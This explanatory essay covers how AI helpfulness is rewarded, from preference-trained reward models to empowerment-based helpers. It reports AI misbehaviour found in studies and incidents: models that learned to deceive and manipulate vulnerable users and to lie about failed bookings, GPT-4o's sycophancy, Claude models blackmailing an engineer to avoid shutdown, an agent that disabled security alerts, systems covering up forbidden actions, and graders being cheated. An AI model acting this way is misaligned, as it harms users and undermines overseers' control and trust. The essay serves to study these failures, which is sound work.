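Developers of chat assistants ask people, or other AI models, which of two answers is better, train a network called a reward model to predict those judgements, and use its predictions as the reward. The same reward model can score a recipe, a cover letter and a computer program, so developers don't need to write a new measure of success for each task. The recipient, here the user, states the goal in words.

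Learned helpfulness rewards are the strongest counterexample to the claim that explicit rewards for helping are hard to scale. The trainer doesn't have to know in advance what each user will want, or write a reward for each new setting, because people can often recognise help without being able to specify it. In the door game, someone could watch two recordings and prefer the one in which the recipient got the apple, without knowing what the switch does.

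### From comparisons to a reward

The reward model gives each answer a score. The Bradley–Terry formula turns two scores into the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

This is the same Boltzmann model, with two actions and β = 1, but the observed behaviour is the rater's choice. Fitting a reward model is therefore a form of inverse reinforcement learning.

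Suppose a user asks whether a business plan is ready to show to a bank. Answer A points out that tax is missing from the plan and shows how to add it, B only points out the omission, and C gives general tips. Raters prefer A to B 73 per cent of the time and B to C 88 per cent of the time. Scores of 3, 2 and 0 fit these choices and imply that raters would prefer A to C 95 per cent of the time, although nobody compared those two.

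The network starts with poor scores and improves one comparison at a time. If it gives the preferred answer 0.2 and the rejected one 0.7, the formula gives the rater's choice a probability of only 38 per cent. The training algorithm then adjusts the network to raise the first score and lower the second. The adjustment is proportional to the error, which is 0.62 here but would be only 0.12 if the preferred answer already scored 2 points higher than the other. Because the same network scores every answer, a correction learned from business plans also changes the scores of answers that no one has rated.

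The last step is to use the score to train the assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this process for ChatGPT. In supervised training, the model first learns to imitate good answers written by people or existing models. It then writes its own answers to new prompts, and reinforcement learning makes higher-rated answers more likely and lower-rated ones less likely.

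Reward models are least reliable for answers unlike those raters saw, so developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Even with this penalty, training can turn a modest preference into a near-certainty. Suppose raters prefer a flattering answer to a candid one 60 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.4 in score. With the usual form of the penalty, the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(score / w), where w is the weight on the penalty, and then rescales. If the two answers started out equally likely and w is 0.1, the assistant will give the flattering answer 98 per cent of the time.

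### Approval and benefit

The score predicts whether someone will approve of an answer shortly after reading it. Whether the answer benefits the user may depend on what happens later, such as how the bank replies. This is another form of the first obstacle, knowing what the recipient wants, because a rater who knows what the user asked for may still be unable to tell which answer will serve the user best.

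A goal stated in words can also be misinterpreted. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes an agent whose user had told it not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to include monitoring notifications and disabled security alerts.

Users know more about their own lives than a hired rater does, so asking them might seem better. Their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks also cost the developer nothing. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of using such clicks as the training signal in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*.

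They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. In each round, it talked with simulated users, who marked some of its conversations as especially good or bad. An algorithm called KTO then trained it on these marks directly, without a separate reward model, and the updated model went into the next round. Other language models played the users. The researchers chose four situations in which they expected trouble:

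| Situation | What earned approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user wants to do something harmful, such as return to drug use | Support for the plan | To encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| A flight or other booking fails, and the user can't see the error | Not mentioning the error | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, and enjoys it at first if they do | The user having gone ahead | To leave out the risks |
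| A user asks a political question that reveals their views | Agreement | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

In these runs every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for people discussing personal problems. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the first situation with mostly sensible users. Only 2 per cent had backgrounds suggesting they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, and only those users rewarded encouragement. The model learned to recognise them and encouraged their harmful plans, but gave everyone else appropriate advice.

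Such a small group matters because exploiting it raises the reward. If each group always approves of its preferred kind of answer, a model that is candid with everyone pleases 98 per cent of users. To please the other 2 per cent as well, it must identify the vulnerable users and exploit them.

The obvious precautions did not work well. In the first situation, mixing standard safety examples into the training data improved the models' scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harm, even when those examples made up three quarters of the data. Using a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking task, though, this filtering led the model to stop lying about successful bookings and instead steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect. Standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity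 often showed no change after training on user feedback, and they showed none when 2 per cent of users were vulnerable.

Simulated users can show which behavior this kind of feedback rewards, but not how many real people give such feedback. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the third situation in particular was unrealistic. They also point out that hired raters are harder to exploit individually, because the model normally knows nothing about who will rate its answers. The model can still learn tricks that work on raters in general.

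A developer could also change how the helper uses feedback. In an assistance game, for example, the helper would treat a thumbs-up as evidence about the user's goal rather than as the goal itself. Another option is to train without approval ratings, for instance by rewarding a coding assistant for increasing the programmer's control over what happens next.

### The GPT-4o update

A real example is an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model, which OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

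The GPT-4o update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI initially assessed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

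This problem came partly from how OpenAI weighted its training signals. It trains its models on many signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users, and has to decide how much each counts. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, and the signal from users' clicks scores the flattering answer 2 points above the candid one. If the click signal has a weight of 0.4, the candid answer scores 0.2 higher overall, but at a weight of 0.6, the flattering answer scores 0.2 higher. With a learned reward, designers don't have to list helpful acts for every task, but they still have to balance the signals by hand, and in this case the balance affected every kind of conversation at once.

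OpenAI's checks before release were no better at separating approval from benefit. The small group of users who tried the update liked it, and results on the company's standard tests were generally good. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because users had liked it, a decision it later called wrong.

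### What a grader costs

Current assistants also work as agents that write software, fill in spreadsheets and use websites. A general impression of helpfulness is a poor reward for this work, because an answer can look convincing even when its code doesn't run. Developers therefore train agents on tasks with their own graders, which may be automatic tests or a language model that checks the result against a list of criteria for that task (a rubric).

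This brings back the second obstacle, the work of writing a reward for each new environment, and it now has a market price. Barber and Denain, writing in the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, collected information from 18 people at AI companies and at start-ups that sell training environments. Their figures date from around the start of 2026:

| Item | Approximate price |
|---|---|
| One task with its grader | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
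| Replica of a website for agents to practise on | $20,000 |
| Accurate replica of a complex product such as Slack | $300,000 |

The price of a simple replica comes from the analyst newsletter SemiAnalysis, which reported that OpenAI had bought hundreds of them. A replica can support hundreds of tasks, so its cost per task may be modest. If a $300,000 replica supports 300 tasks, and each task costs another $1,000, the total is $2,000 a task. Coding environments more often contain only one task, but they are relatively cheap to set up.

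These prices are high compared with the cost of having a rater choose between two answers, but large developers can afford them. The news site The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. At $200 to $2,000 each, $1 billion would buy 500,000 to 5 million tasks, not counting the replicas. Computing power costs much more overall. Barber and Denain cite a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research and development in 2026.

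The comparison is closer for a single task. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes that a model attempts each task 64 times per training run, using 500,000 tokens (word fragments) per attempt at $15 per million, which comes to $480. Reusing the task in five runs brings the total to $2,400, so a developer who saves a few hundred dollars on a faulty grader could waste much more on computing power. Mechanize sells such tasks and so has an interest in this argument, but the calculation is easy to repeat with other assumptions.

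Much of the expense goes into making graders hard to cheat. The people Barber and Denain interviewed consistently named resistance to cheating as the most important sign of quality. A model asked to fix a bug may search for a published solution or look through later versions of the code that already contain the fix. One founder said preventing this takes many rounds of checking. Even an honest solution can pass every test and still be poorly designed, because the tests cover only what their author thought to check.

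Tasks also have to suit the model's current ability. If the model's attempts at a task all fail or all succeed, it learns nothing from comparing them. Several interviewees wanted an initial success rate of at least 2 or 3 per cent. At a 2 per cent success rate, 64 attempts have about a 73 per cent chance of including at least one success, compared with 12 per cent at a 0.2 per cent rate. One interviewee suggested dropping a task once the model solves it about 70 per cent of the time. Even a perfect grader may therefore become useless as the model improves, and the developer then needs harder tasks.

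Writing one general set of rules for all tasks would take less work than writing a separate rubric for each. However, *Aligning Judge Models to be Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem et al., 2026) found that AI judges apply a rule more leniently when it is part of a longer list. In one case, an assistant told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks, without mentioning a doctor. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it was given only the rule against giving regulated advice, but not when it was given all of OpenAI's Model Spec, which contains that rule.

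The inconsistency grew with the number of rules for every model tested. Prompting the judge to reason in a structured way didn't reliably help, but training the judge further and making the rules clearer did. A developer could also check each rule separately, but with 100 rules, every answer would need 100 checks.

### Does the training carry over?

Developers can't build a grader for everything users will ask for, so they rely on training in some situations to improve behaviour in others. The people who sell training tasks have only impressions of how well this works. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics problems are easy to produce, but that training on them transfers less well to other abilities.

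The evidence on ethical behaviour is better. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied tests in which an AI agent has a goal and an unethical way of achieving it. In one fictional scenario, the agent can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, and Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes did so. The researchers concluded that this was largely because most of the models' training in helpful and harmless behaviour at the time consisted of ordinary chat without tool use. Preference training had been sufficient for conversation but did not carry over well enough when the model could act.

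The researchers first tried examples that closely resembled the tests. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant passed up similar temptations, but this reduced the average rate of misconduct across three tests only from 22 to 15 per cent. They also tried selecting the transcripts with the preference model, Anthropic's term for the reward model it used in training. The results were even worse, probably because the preference model judged behaviour in these situations poorly, even though a reward model can give any text a score.

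Examples in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasons worked much better, as did material that looked nothing like the tests:

| Training material | Signal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant resists temptations like those in the tests | Supervised examples | Misconduct falls from 22% to 15% |
| The same kind of cases, with ethical reasons | Supervised examples | About 3%, or 1% with three times as much text |
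| Assistant advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | Supervised examples | About 1%, with 28 times less text than the 1% result above |
| Documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs | Supervised prediction of text | Blackmail falls from 65% to 19% |
| Harmful requests in chat, with unneeded tools and varied instructions added | Reward | Slightly faster improvement during training |

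The last two rows come from separate experiments with different starting points, so their results aren't directly comparable with the rest. The constitution is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why.

The advice examples are the most interesting for a designer who wants to avoid tuning for each environment. In them, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice, whereas in the tests the assistant itself has to act. The model trained on advice also had the best overall result in a broader automated audit. Training on cases like the tests improved test scores but did not reduce misconduct in separate audits. That is worse than no effect, because the problem remains and the developer loses a warning sign.

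Most of these methods use supervised examples rather than rewards. Kutasov and colleagues chose them mainly because they are quicker to experiment with, and report similar effects from the same prompts in reinforcement learning with suitable rewards. The content of the training material may therefore matter more than the kind of signal. The quality of the material also made a large difference. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit the constitution more closely, misconduct rose from about 1 to 19 per cent. The gains from the constitution documents lasted through later training with rewards, but the researchers don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its other training tasks reward cheating.

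The tests also measure harm to bystanders, such as the blackmailed engineer, more than benefit to the user, so a model that flatters its users could still pass all of them.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is more pessimistic about alignment training in general. Lindsey wrote seven months later, for the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, that such training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The team has made generalisation one of its research topics. Lindsey adds that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

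The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues also found that the most obvious kind of training failed to carry over. Developers still have to find out which kind of training a given dataset provides, and tests are an imperfect guide. OpenAI compared how often its models respected warnings in tests and in real use. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the tests were useful for ranking models. But some models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, apparently in part because of how they interpreted the tests' purpose.

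## Rewarding the options left open to others

Every reward discussed so far depends on what the recipient wants or approves of. In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer and colleagues reward the helper for leaving the recipient more options, regardless of the recipient's goal. Such a helper should open the door whether the recipient wants the apple, the view or somewhere to sit. If this works, the trainer doesn't need to find out the recipient's goal and could use the same reward in any environment where the helper can tell what the recipient is able to do.

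### Counting options

Franzmeyer and colleagues call these options the recipient's choice and measure this choice in three ways. All three measures depend on the states the recipient might occupy n steps from now if it keeps following its own policy.

- Discrete choice is the number of states it could be in.
- Entropic choice also takes account of how likely each state is. It is −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s), where p(s) is the probability of state s and the sum runs over all states.
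- Immediate choice looks one step ahead and assumes that every action leads to a different state. It is −Σ π(a) log₂ π(a), where π(a) is the probability that the recipient takes action a.

Entropic choice uses the formula for entropy, which measures in bits how hard an outcome is to predict. If the recipient is equally likely to end up in any of five cells, its entropic choice is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. With two equally likely cells, it is 1 bit. A helper that opens a door, raising the number of reachable cells from two to five, gains 1.32 in reward for that step.

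Unequal probabilities lower entropic choice. Suppose the recipient can reach five cells but heads for one of them 90 per cent of the time and for each of the others 2.5 per cent of the time. Its discrete choice is 5, but its entropic choice is only 0.67 bits, less than that of a recipient equally likely to enter either of two cells. A recipient with a clear goal can therefore look as though it has few options.

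The helper learns to maximise the discounted sum of the recipient's choice over time. In a shared environment, the state includes both the helper's and the recipient's positions, so the helper could raise the entropy just by moving around. The researchers prevent this by measuring the variety of states for fixed helper actions. In the grid games, they assume that the helper stays still for the next n steps. The helper estimates the probabilities by counting which states follow which, separately for each of its own positions. It does not need the recipient's reward or a simulator.

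### Empowerment

Entropy doesn't distinguish between places the recipient can choose to go and places it may end up by chance. Suppose the recipient stands on ice and slides to one of five cells at random, whatever it does. Its entropic choice is 2.32 bits, the same as if it could walk to any of the five, so a helper with this reward might lead it onto the ice.

An older measure, empowerment, subtracts this kind of randomness. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed it in 2005. It uses mutual information, which is how much an observer learns about one thing by being told another:

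I(actions; later state) = H(later state) − H(later state, given the actions)

H stands for entropy. Empowerment is the largest value of I over all the ways the agent could choose its next n actions. On the ice, knowing the recipient's actions doesn't help us predict where it will end up, so both terms are 2.32 bits and its empowerment is zero. On firm ground, the second term is zero, so the recipient's empowerment is 2.32 bits.

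Empowerment equals entropic choice if actions have deterministic outcomes and we use the recipient's actual policy instead of the best possible one. Franzmeyer and colleagues chose entropic choice, the simpler measure, because a helper can estimate it from observed states. To estimate empowerment, the helper would also have to know which actions the recipient can take and try them in a simulator.

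### Why more options should help

The case for this reward comes from instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same intermediate ones, such as gaining resources and staying in operation. Researchers usually discuss it as a danger, because it suggests that AI systems may seek power whatever their purpose. Franzmeyer and colleagues instead use it to argue that if most goals require the same means, a helper can provide those means without knowing the goal.

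Suppose one action leads to a small set of possible futures and another leads to a larger set that contains a copy of the smaller one. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that, for most ways of drawing a reward function at random, the second action is more likely to be the best. For example, a corridor might lead left to one room and right to three. If the values of the four rooms are independent draws from the same distribution, the best room is on the right 75 per cent of the time.

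The theorem guarantees nothing about any particular recipient. The best room is on the left one time in four, and in those cases a helper that had closed the left door to open the right one would have done harm. Opening a door without closing another is safe for almost any goal. Trading some options for others is risky, and a helper that maximises a total will do so whenever the total rises.

People's goals aren't random draws either. Suppose a helper can unlock a hall with 20 empty cells or a cupboard that holds the recipient's medicine. If the state records only positions, the helper will unlock the hall, because that gives the recipient more positions to reach. The designer could add the medicine to the state, but would first have to realise that it matters.

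Philosophers have found similar gaps in the thesis itself. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, concludes that it contains some truth but may have limited predictive use, because we can't always rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its final goals. For instance, it's hard to say whether a bicycle or a library card gives someone more options until we know what they like doing. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) adds that the thesis doesn't settle how much power an agent will want. Most people pursue money at some point, but few would rob a bank for it and hardly anyone wants to rule the world. A helper that maximises its recipient's options, by contrast, would keep trying to increase them however many the recipient already had.

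### The door and the dead end

Franzmeyer and colleagues tested the helper in the door game and in a variant where the door is always open and the apple lies at the end of a narrow passage. There the recipient needs no help, but the helper can do harm by standing in the entrance to the passage. They tried looking 1, 3 and 12 steps ahead, with discount factors of 0.1 and 0.7 for the helper.

With a long horizon and the higher discount factor, the helper passed both tests. It stood on the switch in the door game and kept out of the way in the dead-end game. This held whether the reward was discrete or entropic choice, and whether the recipient had learned beforehand or was learning at the same time.

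Other settings failed. With a short horizon and the lower discount factor, the helper left the door shut. This makes sense because, at a horizon of one step, an open door adds to the recipient's choice only when the recipient is right next to it. With a short horizon and the higher discount factor, the helper stood in the entrance to the passage and blocked the recipient from reaching its apple.

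If the recipient picks among its five actions at random, its entropic choice one step ahead is 2.32 bits in the open. At the end of the passage it is 0.72 bits, because four of the five actions leave the recipient where it is and one takes it back. A helper that values the recipient's future choice therefore gains by keeping it out of the passage. At a horizon of 12 steps, however, the recipient can reach every cell from either place, so its discrete choice is the same in both and the helper gains nothing by keeping it out.

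The method therefore still needs some manual tuning, though the designer sets two numbers instead of listing helpful events. One combination worked in both games, but the researchers could identify it only because they knew that the recipient wanted the apple. A designer who didn't know the recipient's goal couldn't make that check, and judging by the reward alone would mistake a blocked passage for a success.

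### Foraging and sharing out resources

In the foraging game, where two agents must stand on different sides of an apple to collect it, the researchers used immediate choice. This was low when the recipient was waiting beside an apple for a partner and high when the recipient could go to several apples. Immediate choice averaged 55.3 per cent of its maximum with a cooperative partner and 19.1 per cent with a partner that moved at random.

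In this game, a helper rewarded for the recipient's options did about as well as one given the recipient's own reward. Both did far better than a helper that acted at random or one trained to visit as many different states as possible. As in Tag, though, the researchers calculated the signal directly from the recipient's policy. The recipient had also already learned to forage with a cooperative partner, so its policy reflected what it could do with help. The policy of a recipient that has never had a competent helper may not reflect this.

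The resource task has no map. At each step, the helper has one unit each of X, Y and Z to hand out or throw away. One consumer tries to use X or Y with equal probability, and the other tries to use Y or Z. Neither can store more than one unit of each resource. The table shows how often their attempts failed.

| Helper | Share of attempts that failed |
|---|---|
| Acting at random | 0.336 |
| Trained on the consumers' rewards | 0.081 |
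| Entropic choice, one or three steps ahead | 0.079 |
| Discrete choice, one step ahead | 0.082 |
| Discrete choice, three steps ahead | 0.071 |

The differences among the trained helpers are tiny compared with the standard deviation of about 0.18. The helpers also had no room left to improve. Because both consumers compete for Y, about one attempt in 12 (0.083) fails in the long run even if the helper always gives Y to a consumer who lacks it.

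The choice-based helpers learned to share almost perfectly without access to the consumers' rewards. The consumers' preferences still affected the signal, because it measured choice under each consumer's own policy. A consumer never uses the resource it dislikes, so an extra unit of that resource opens up no new states. This makes the method more useful than a simple count of possibilities, but it also depends more on the recipient's goals than its name suggests. The method could not distinguish a consumer that disliked a resource from one that avoided it because it had never learned to use it.

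### Helping people who are trapped

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, had already used empowerment to train helpers. AvE is short for "assistance via empowerment". Its reward is

general reward + c × (the person's empowerment)

where the general reward covers things such as avoiding collisions, and c is a weight.

Du and colleagues first tested their helper in a grid where heavy blocks trap a simulated person, either in a corner or in the centre. The helper can move the blocks. They compared it with a helper that inferred the goal from the person's movements. The table shows how often the person reached the goal within 1,000 steps.

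| Helper | Person in a corner | Person in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% | 100% |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92% | 55% |
| Infers the goal, with every cell a candidate | 90% | 50% |
| Maximises empowerment | 100% | 100% |

Goal inference failed when the helper put a block on the cell the person was trying to reach. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the helper no new information about the goal, and neither made progress. A helper that increases empowerment would have moved the block again.

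This is good evidence that ignoring the goal can be safer than guessing it from a poor list. But the empowerment helper was slower. From the centre, people needed 4.8 steps on average with it, compared with 2.57 when the helper had the right short list. The test also suits empowerment, because nearly every goal requires freeing the trapped person. Du and colleagues conclude that goal inference is better when the designer can supply a short, correct list, and suggest combining the two methods.

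In their second test, 20 people played Lunar Lander with a copilot that could override their controls but couldn't see the landing site. Calculating empowerment exactly would have taken too long, so the researchers instead simulated ten random sequences of actions from the current position and measured how widely the lander's final positions varied. One copilot was rewarded only for how the game went, including successful landings, and another also received the empowerment bonus. Players landed successfully 17 per cent of the time with the first copilot and 33 per cent with the second, which kept the lander slower and steadier.

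Du and colleagues tried values of the weight c from 0.00001 to 10 and got the best results with 0.001. When c was too high, the copilot kept the lander hovering instead of letting it land, because a lander on the ground has nowhere left to go. This is the dead-end problem again, and here too the researchers found the right value by counting landings, even though the copilot was not supposed to need that goal. They also kept the reward for landing in the training, so the bonus supplemented an external reward instead of replacing it.

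Franzmeyer and colleagues later ran AvE in their own two grid games, using its published settings but varying the horizon from 1 to 12 steps. AvE opened the door only at horizons of 2 to 5 and stayed out of the recipient's way only at 1 and 2, so it passed both tests only at 2. It failed both at the original setting of 10. They suggest that it failed because its substitute measure mixes the helper's own empowerment with the recipient's.

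### Estimating influence in larger environments

Random simulations become less informative as an environment grows. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) replaced them with neural networks that learn from experience. It also used a different quantity, effective empowerment, which measures how much the person's current action influences later states under the policy they actually follow, rather than the one that would give them the most control.

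The method compares two networks' predictions of a future state. One network is given the current state, the helper's action and the person's action, while the other isn't given the person's action. If the first network predicts a 0.4 probability that there will soon be an onion in the pot, and the second predicts 0.1, the person's action has made that future four times as likely, which counts as log₂ 4 = 2 bits of influence. The helper's reward is this difference between the two predictions. The researchers train the networks to distinguish between states that actually followed and states that occurred at other times.

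They also proved a link between empowerment and the person's own reward, which earlier work had lacked. If the helper looks far enough ahead, then

√(effective empowerment) ≤ (β / e) × (the person's average reward)

where β is the person's rationality in the Boltzmann model and e is about 2.72. High empowerment therefore guarantees a certain average reward. But the average runs over goals spread evenly across every state in the environment, and the proof assumes that the person can eventually reach all of them. If some goals are more common than others, the helper's reward needs a correction that favours the more common ones, and someone has to find out which those are.

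Myers and colleagues tested the method in the grid with blocks and in the cooking game Overcooked, with a simulated person trained to imitate human players. With two blocks, AvE learned faster than the new method and ended up about as good. With five or more, AvE did worse than a helper that moved at random, while the new method still worked. The Overcooked results were as follows.

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferred reward | AvE | Random helper |
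|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The new method did best in all three kitchens. The helper with an inferred reward did no better than a random helper in two of them, and much worse than the random helper in Cramped Room, where a wrong guess can easily put the helper in the way.

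Increasing a person's influence is different from improving results. In one Coordination Ring episode, the helper waited for the person to put an onion in an empty pot and then added one of its own, although another pot was nearly full. This gave the person's action more effect, but filling the other pot might have produced soup sooner.

The method requires the helper to see the person's actions and learn by trial and error alongside them, and the researchers didn't test it with real people. They warn that empowerment can conflict with what someone wants. For example, a family that decides to have a child will have fewer options for holidays, but nobody would want an assistant to discourage them for that reason.

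### A coding assistant that stops early

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to a language model that suggests code as a programmer types. Such assistants often write a long block, the programmer accepts it, and then has to repair the part that rested on a wrong assumption. Ellis and colleagues wanted an assistant that writes the obvious part and stops where the programmer has a decision to make. They trained it as follows:

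1. Take a finished program and cut it at a random point.
2. Have a language model estimate how likely the rest of the program is, one token at a time.
3. Find the longest continuation whose combined probability is still above a threshold.
4. Train the assistant to suggest that much and no more.

If the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.5, the combined probability is 0.92 after three tokens and 0.46 after four. With a threshold of 0.8, the assistant learns to suggest three tokens and leave the fourth to the programmer. The method doesn't require ratings, tests of the code or a statement of what the programmer wants.

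The link to empowerment is weaker here. An easily predicted token gives the programmer little influence over the finished program, so the programmer loses little by letting the assistant write it. But a token that is hard to predict doesn't necessarily give the programmer more influence. A variable's name may be hard to predict and make no difference to what the program does, yet the assistant will stop for it just as it would for a choice between two algorithms.

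In simulations, other language models played the programmer on 554 competition problems. With Gemma-3-27B-it as the programmer, an assistant based on the small model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct led to a correct program 17.6 per cent of the time, compared with 7.0 per cent for the best alternative way of training or limiting the same model. With a larger Llama model as the programmer, the rates were 28.2 and 17.0 per cent.

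Eighteen people then spent 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order, on one of two short Python problems. One assistant had the extra training, and the other was the same model without it, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion.

| | Trained to empower | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per participant | about 208 | about 333 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
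| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The preference is clear for such a small group, but the other figures are harder to interpret. Participants accepted a larger share of the new assistant's suggestions, but it made fewer, so each participant accepted about 17, compared with about 21 from the rival. They also deleted fewer characters of the new assistant's text, which may only reflect its shorter suggestions. If accepted suggestions were of average length, participants deleted 22 per cent of the new assistant's text and 16 per cent of the rival's.

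The study also measured what people liked, not whether they solved more of the problem or kept more control over their code. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines real conversations with AI assistants, warns that training for short-term satisfaction may disempower people in the long run. The coding assistant's training didn't use the participants' approval, though, so their approval is better evidence than it would be for an assistant trained to win it.

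This method also required tuning a threshold for how likely a suggestion had to be. The threshold was 80 per cent in the simulations but only about 6 per cent in the user study, a value Ellis and colleagues chose because participants in a pilot study tended to prefer it. All the tests used competition-style problems, and ordinary software may need a different threshold.

### People the helper isn't trying to help

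Rewarding a helper for one person's options gives it no reason to protect anyone else's. A robot that clears a path for its owner can pile boxes in front of a neighbour's door. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, studied how often this happens. They placed a user, a bystander and an assistant in randomly generated 5 × 5 grids with walls and movable boxes. They trained assistants either to maximise the user's effective empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it. They compared the bystander's empowerment over three steps with what it would have been if the assistant had acted at random.

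The paper's 2026 revision covers 400 layouts, 100 for each of four sets of abilities. The table shows how often the bystander lost control over its surroundings.

| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Also freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

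The losses came about in several ways. An assistant that could only push boxes moved them towards the bystander's goal, then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. One that could also pull boxes built a narrow gap and stayed in it. One that could move any box left a bystander shut in a corner because the user had no use for that corner. When given the power to freeze, the goal-inferring assistant used it whenever the bystander tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues think it treated the bystander's movements as interference. The empowerment-maximising assistant expected the bystander to move at random and planned around it, so it had less reason to freeze.

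These percentages include any fall in the bystander's empowerment, however small, so an assistant that was equally likely to help or harm the bystander would score about 50 per cent. Only the 96 per cent is far above that. The comparison is with an assistant that moves boxes at random, and so sometimes frees people by accident, not with having no assistant. The program that generates the layouts always starts the user in a cell with few exits and puts boxes beside it, so we can't infer from these rates how common the problem would be in an ordinary room.

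The comparison between the two objectives is more reliable because both were tested on the same layouts. For the two more capable assistants, rewarding the user's options did much less harm to bystanders than pursuing the user's inferred goal. Harm to bystanders rose with ability when assistants pursued the inferred goal, but fell with ability when they were rewarded for the user's options.

### Dividing control between people

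The obvious remedy is to include the bystander's empowerment in the assistant's objective along with the user's. Yang and colleagues tried this in a separate set of 110 layouts, where players had to fetch a key before their goal counted. An assistant that served only the user disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of those layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander also earned more reward, but the user earned significantly less.

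The researchers gave the two people equal weight and acknowledge that the method doesn't determine whose control should come first. Everyone's empowerment is measured in bits, whereas different people's rewards have no common unit. But a bit isn't worth the same to everyone. Each doubling of someone's options adds one bit, so simply adding up bits counts giving a second option to someone who has one the same as giving 50 more to someone who has 50. With more bystanders, the assistant would also need to know what actions each can take.

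Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, designed a formula that deals with both inequality and the missing link between empowerment and goals. They start with a wide set of goals that a person might have. For each goal g, C_g is the probability that the person attains it, discounted for delay. A person's power is then

I = log₂ Σ (C_g)^ζ

where the sum runs over all the goals and they suggest ζ = 2. Someone who can attain any of eight goals with certainty has a power of 3 bits. Raising C_g to a power above 1 favours reliable options, so four goals that each succeed half the time count for no more than one certain goal.

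To combine people, they use

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ × I)

where the sum runs over everyone affected and ξ sets how strongly the formula favours those with little power. Take ξ = 1, one person with a single attainable goal and another with 50. Doubling the first person's options raises P by 0.97, while doubling the second person's raises it by only 0.014. A helper with this objective would free the trapped bystander before it gave the user more room.

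The helper doesn't need to know which goal anyone actually has, but it needs a model of how people would act on each possible goal, which brings back some of the difficulties of modelling human behaviour. Somebody also has to draw up the set of goals, and listing "eat an apple" separately for ten kinds of apple would overstate how much power an orchard gives someone. Heitzig and Potham derive the shape of their formulas from stated principles, including one that moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one should count as an improvement. These principles narrow down the values of ζ, ξ and the other parameters, but the designer still has to choose among those that remain. Heitzig and Potham have worked out the consequences for stylised situations and plan to test the approach in a companion paper.
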